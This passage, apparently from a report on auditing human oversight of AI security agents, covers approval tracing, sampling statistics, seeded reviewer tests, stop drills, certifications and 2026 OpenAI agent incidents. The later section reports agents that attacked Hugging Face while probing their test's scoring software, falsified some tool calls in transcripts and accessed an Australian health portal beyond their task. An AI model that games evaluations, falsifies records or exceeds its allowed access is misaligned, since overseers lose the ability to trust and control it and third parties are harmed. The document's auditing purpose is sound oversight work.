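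Public auditors separate the claims in a similar way. When the Australian National Audit Office examined Services Australia, which runs the public health insurer Medicare, it asked separately whether the agency had designed and implemented incident procedures and whether it had implemented its response and recovery processes effectively. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that the agency made regular backups but did not test whether it could recover anything from them. The backups would pass a check for existence and probably one for operation.

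Approval records have a similar gap. In a European Commission forum discussion titled *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from demonstrating what it looked like when the decision was made. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that nobody can establish afterwards whether the reviewer could still intervene unless software captured it at the time. A third participant expected AI agents to collect most of this evidence. They may, but an agent can't record an analyst's reasons if she never gave any.

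### Tracing a case in both directions

An auditor can check whether the approval gate operated by following an alert forward. For alert 77120, that means finding the case, the agent's proposal, the policy result, the approval, the command and the outcome. The auditor also checks whether analyst 117 was authorised to approve suspensions that night, whether her approval came before the command and covered the same account for the same four hours, and whether policy 22 was the version in force. The auditor should pick alerts from the SIEM's full list, because a list of cases leaves out every alert that the assistant closed before a case existed.

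Forward tracing can't find an action that never had an alert or a case. To find such actions, the auditor works backwards from every suspension in the identity system and looks for its approval. The auditor should extract the list of suspensions directly from the identity system, since one the SOC prepares may leave out the same actions as its audit trail.

Suppose the identity system attributes 412 suspensions to triage-agent-03 in one quarter. Of these, 405 match a valid approval for the same account, and four fall within limits that a manager approved in advance. Three are left:

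- An analyst approved one of them two minutes after it ran. Somebody let the agent act first and tidied up the paperwork afterwards.
- One has an approval for a different account, which points to a fault in how the gate ties approvals to commands.
- One has no approval at all.

The suspension with no approval means that the agent has a way around the approval gate, which it could also use to suspend an administrator. The company needs to find that route, even though three in 412 is a rate of only 0.7%.

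Refused requests should be checked in the same way. If the analyst refused a suspension at 03:10 but the identity system shows a password reset for the same employee at 03:12, the refusal had no practical effect.

Software can compare all 412 suspensions with their approvals, so sampling them is unnecessary. Sampling would also be risky because control failures tend to cluster. If the gate was down for one night and nine of the quarter's 900 containment actions ran without approval, a random sample of 60 actions would miss all nine more than half the time. Sampling is for questions that need a person's judgement, such as whether the evidence on the screen justified the approval.

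### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor reads 60 randomly chosen approvals and finds adequate grounds for every one. If the true share of inadequate approvals is p, the chance of drawing n good cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor checks a random sample of 60 approvals and finds none inadequate, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of inadequate approvals is 4.9%. Among 1,000 approvals, nearly 50 could therefore be inadequate. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives a quick estimate of this limit.

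| Cases sampled | Failures found | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

All of these figures assume random sampling, meaning that every case in the period had the same chance of selection. They don't apply if the SOC manager picked the cases, or if the auditor took the first 60 of the month. A subtler mistake is to replace a case because its record is missing. A missing record is a failure, and replacing the case removes that failure from the sample.

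Random sampling also tends to miss rare actions. If suspensions of administrators make up 2% of all containment actions, a random sample of 60 will include about one on average, and about three in ten such samples will include none. The auditor should sample these suspensions separately or, since there are so few, review them all.

The auditor and the company also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. If the audit tests whether the control operated, an approval with the reason left blank is a failure, even though the suspension may have been correct.

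### Forty seeded test cases

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations they stop, by seeding the review queue with test cases whose answers are known. If a team adds 40 wrong recommendations over a month and the reviewers stop 26 of them, the catch rate is 65%. Reading old approvals is a poor way to measure this, because the auditor often can't tell which of the assistant's recommendations were wrong.

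With only 40 cases, luck could have moved that figure a long way. A common method for putting a range around a proportion is the Wilson interval, where c is the observed rate, n the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(c + z²/2n ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 26 out of 40, this gives a range of roughly 50% to 78%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. In the earlier cost test, asking before shutting down the identity server was worthwhile if reviewers caught at least 38% of wrong shutdowns. The whole range is above 38%, so the company can keep that approval step with some confidence, provided the test cases resembled wrong shutdowns. The company couldn't use the same test to prove that training had worked, because if reviewers stopped 31 of 40 the next month, the rise from 65% to 78% could easily be chance. Estimating a rate near 65% to within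 five percentage points takes about 350 cases.

The calculation assumes that the 40 cases are a random sample of the assistant's real mistakes, but people who invent test cases tend to choose obvious ones. It is better to reuse the assistant's past errors, with names and dates changed, and keep the different kinds in roughly their natural proportions. The team should also spread the cases across shifts and reviewers, because if one analyst handles 30 of the 40, the result mostly measures her performance.

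A reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 40 wrong recommendations seeded in the queue, so the queue also needs seeded recommendations that are correct. Reviewers who refuse 26 of the 40 wrong ones and 2 of 40 correct ones can tell them apart. If they refuse 24 of the correct ones instead of 2, they are close to guessing.

During a test, the gate has to withhold the command even if the analyst approves it, or the command will lock out a real user. Analysts mustn't be able to recognise a test from details such as a day-old account. Once the test is over, the organisation should mark the case as a test in the record so that nobody counts it as an incident.

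### Why approval rates mislead

The two invented teams below both have a 99% approval rate, one because its assistant is accurate and the other because its reviewers aren't paying attention.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong ones refused | 9 | 6 |
| Correct ones refused | 1 | 4 |
| **Approval rate** | **99%** | **99%** |
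| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Errors approved | 1 | 54 |

A dashboard that counts only approvals and refusals can't show the difference between these teams, because nobody has yet worked out which recommendations were wrong. Seeding the queue with test cases that have known errors would show it quickly. If each team stopped the same share of wrong recommendations in a test as it does in real work, Team A would stop about 36 out of 40 and Team B about four.

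A second analyst could also re-examine 200 randomly chosen approvals from each team. She would probably find no errors at Team A and about 11 at Team B. Unlike the seeded test, this check depends on the assistant as well as the reviewers. A team with careless reviewers and a nearly perfect assistant would have few errors until the assistant got worse. A company needs both measurements to know where its errors come from.

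The override rate, the share of recommendations that analysts refuse or change, is also hard to interpret. If it falls from 5% to 1% after a model update, the assistant may have improved, or the analysts may have decided to trust it. Setting a target makes the measure less reliable, because analysts who have to override 5% of recommendations can meet the target by refusing correct ones.

Decision time is a little more useful, but mainly at the extremes. An analyst who approves 40 requests in a minute hasn't read them. Between the extremes, ten seconds may be enough to review a match with known malware, and ten minutes may include a break. A team can check whether decision time is informative in its own queue by comparing how long reviewers spent on the seeded errors they caught and on those they missed. If the times are about the same, setting a minimum reading time won't help.

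De La Cruz and colleagues suggest indicators of control over AI-assisted security work, including approval records, blocked unsafe queries and the completeness of the audit log. These mostly show that the controls were operating. A month with no blocked queries could also mean either that the assistant proposed nothing unsafe or that somebody switched the check off. The team can find out which by submitting a query that the check must block.

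### Second review of closed alerts

Random sampling is a weak check on whether the assistant closed alerts correctly. If a second analyst re-examines 300 random closures and agrees with all of them, up to 1% of closures could still be wrong by the earlier calculation, which is 30 a day in a SOC that closes 3,000 alerts a day. Ndichu and colleagues cite a rate of about one real attack in 10,000 alerts. At that rate, an assistant that closed every alert without examining it would pass the 300-case review 97% of the time.

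So a random second review can find common faults, such as closures that cite the wrong evidence, but it says almost nothing about missed attacks. To measure those, the team has to supply attacks. De La Cruz and colleagues list several kinds of test that should come before broad claims about a system's performance in a SOC:

- **Historical replay** runs the assistant on past incidents whose outcome the team already knows.
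- **Purple-team exercises** have staff imitate an attack in cooperation with the defenders, so everyone knows afterwards which alerts should have stayed open.
- **Shadow mode** gives the assistant live alerts while analysts make the decisions without using its output.
- **Limited production** lets the assistant's output count, within a narrow scope.

Replaying past attacks takes few resources, but the model's training data may include the well-known ones. A purple-team exercise tests the whole path, including the human reviewers, but few companies can run enough of them to measure the catch rate precisely. For example, stopping eight of ten simulated attacks is consistent with a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%.

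Targeted reviews find more mistakes than random ones. A team might re-examine all closures that involve administrators, and any closure where the employee later reported something odd. It can also start from confirmed break-ins and look for closed alerts on the same accounts in the months before. These reviews don't give an overall error rate, because the team chose the cases for being suspicious. It should therefore report their results separately from those of the random sample.

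However the cases are sampled, the second reviewer should judge the evidence before seeing the original verdict, because the verdict can sway her just as the AI's answer can sway the first reviewer. She should also see only the evidence that was available when the original decision was made, since closing a case may have been sensible then even if it looks foolish months later.

### Drills in stopping and reversing actions

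The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what AI systems do, and should have ways to interrupt or halt an agent. A stop button in the console is evidence that such a mechanism exists, but only using it, in a drill or a real incident, can show that it works. A drill lets the organisation find out before an incident.

In a useful drill, the team gives the agent a queue of harmless work on test accounts and spare laptops, then, without warning, asks the person on shift to stop it. The team measures how long this takes and how many actions the agent completes after the order. If the agent isolates one laptop every ten seconds and stopping it takes four minutes, it isolates 24 more laptops. The same person then has to list what the agent did and undo all of it, and somebody else checks that each account and laptop works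 again.

The drill should sometimes include complications that could arise in a real incident. The analyst who knows the procedure might be on holiday, the identity system might be slow, or the agent might have suspended the account that the analyst would normally use to restore access. If nobody has an account that the agent can't suspend, it is much better for the organisation to find that out in a drill than during an incident.

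A few successful drills don't prove much about reliability. Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%, by the same calculation as for sampled cases. Drills are more useful for finding things the team can repair, since each failure reveals one, and for giving the company realistic times to use when deciding how many machines an agent may isolate alone.

### Whether reviewers can do the job

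Seeded test cases show whether reviewers can find errors, while training certificates show only that they attended a course. A company should still be careful about using the test cases to score individuals. An analyst who catches three of five errors has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 88% for her detection rate, which is too wide to distinguish her from most of her colleagues. Individual results are more useful as feedback on which errors a reviewer missed.

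Reviewers' authority is easier to check than their competence. An auditor can ask the night analyst to refuse a test request and stop the agent, and see whether her account allows both. The auditor can also check what happened after real refusals. If analysts refused 30 suspensions in a quarter and managers reversed 24 of those refusals without new evidence, the analysts' authority is mostly nominal. The auditor can use rosters and queue lengths to check whether reviewers had enough time.

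In the forum discussion that Phiri started, Cristina Chiorsac complained that organisations treat oversight as a control point when they should treat it as a human capability. For the auditor, this means talking to reviewers as well as reading their records. An analyst may explain something the logs are unlikely to contain, such as that everyone approves requests from one particular rule because refusing them leads to a call from the sales director.

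### Certificates and assurance reports

Vendors often answer questions about oversight with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, which is the set of roles, policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its use or development of AI. BSI, a company that certifies organisations, says on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that certification applies to this management system. In separate guidance, BSI adds that the standard doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

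The certificate involves continuing outside scrutiny. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes the companion standard for certification bodies, which covers audit time, surveillance audits, recertification and withdrawal of a certificate. A certified company has therefore persuaded an outside auditor that it has a working process for managing AI risks. The certificate does not show what share of wrong suspensions the company's night analysts stop, and its scope may not include the security assistant.

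A SOC 2 report contains an independent accounting firm's opinion on a service provider's controls. SOC here stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually several months. Accountants call this "operating effectiveness", which is confusing because it means that the control ran as the provider described it. If the description says that a person approves every suspension, a Type 2 audit can test whether people approved them, but it doesn't normally test whether they noticed suspensions that were wrong.

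According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 both address risk and security but differ in scope. It matters just as much whose controls a SOC 2 report covers. A report on the assistant's vendor may be good evidence that the vendor protects its logs, but the analysts who approve suspensions work for the customer. Such reports often list controls that the customer must operate, and reviewing the AI's proposals may well be one of them.

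Version 1.1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 areas and comes with materials for assessments and audits, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A company can use it to find missing controls. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co, classes the matrix as a framework of controls and ISO/IEC 42001 as a certifiable management system.

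ISO/IEC 42001 and the matrix overlap a good deal. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports no gap between them for 59% of the items it mapped and a full gap for only 2%. To reach Level 2 of its STAR for AI programme, an organisation submits an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a validated questionnaire based on the matrix. A buyer who treats the certificate and the Level 2 listing as separate evidence is therefore partly counting the same audit twice.

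The matrix also doesn't yet fully address autonomous behaviour or the loss of human oversight, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). In April, the alliance's new foundation announced an annex on both topics.

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A management system for AI exists and an outside body audits it periodically | How well people oversee one particular assistant |
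| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The provider's stated controls operated during the period | Whether reviewers caught errors; anything the customer does |
| AI Controls Matrix assessment | Which recommended controls are present, and which are missing | Whether those controls change any outcome |

A buyer can ask the vendor for more than the certificate. The most useful additions are the scope statement, the exceptions the auditor found, and the results of any seeded tests. The buyer will have to run the tests on its own reviewers itself.

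### The 2026 OpenAI incidents as a test of records

Two incidents in 2026 show how far investigators can reconstruct an agent's behaviour from its records, though neither involved a SOC assistant. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that compromised Hugging Face in July were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agent that entered an Australian health statistics portal in June was answering research questions in another internal test.

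Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

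With these, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also established the order of events from 7 to 13 July and which agents had assigned work to others. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the software that scored their test worked, not to steal its answers. This conclusion is less certain than the counts because it depends partly on the agents' written reasoning.

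METR also tested whether its records were complete, much as an auditor traces actions backwards. The investigators chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of that activity.

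About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise. It found no case of an agent successfully editing a transcript afterwards, but could not rule this out. A SOC faces the same risk if its agents keep their own records, which is a reason to have separate software keep them.

Several of the other difficulties could easily occur in a company:

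- On 6 July, before the main events, OpenAI replaced the server on which earlier agents had left messages. By OpenAI's account this erased the messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.
- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
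- OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board.
- There was far too much text for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

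The investigators were only partly independent. OpenAI selected the data and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It could not rerun the main model from the incident because OpenAI had taken it out of use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

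In the Australian case, the relevant records existed for weeks before anyone found them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, taken from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Time since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the Medicare statistics portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access | Up to 54 days |
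| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 days |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 days |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 days |

The access therefore went unnoticed for up to 54 days at OpenAI and for 84 days at the agency that ran the portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the access. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the access "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

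OpenAI found the access only by searching its old records. Its wider search for such incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Keeping the logs made that search possible, but nobody had looked at the relevant entries for weeks. A SOC can check for the same delay by having an agent take one harmless action outside its permitted scope and timing how long someone takes to notice.

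OpenAI's 29-day delay between its internal note and its email was a different kind of failure. The company told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Kwon later told the inquiry that sharing partial information sooner would have been better. The government has since accepted a recommendation to make such reports mandatory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

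Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported in late September that security researchers doubted whether the agent had needed to hack anything, and that neither OpenAI nor the government had released activity logs. OpenAI says that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. The reliability of that finding depends on how complete the company's logs are, and the natural way to check it is to compare it with the portal's own logs, which the agency controls.
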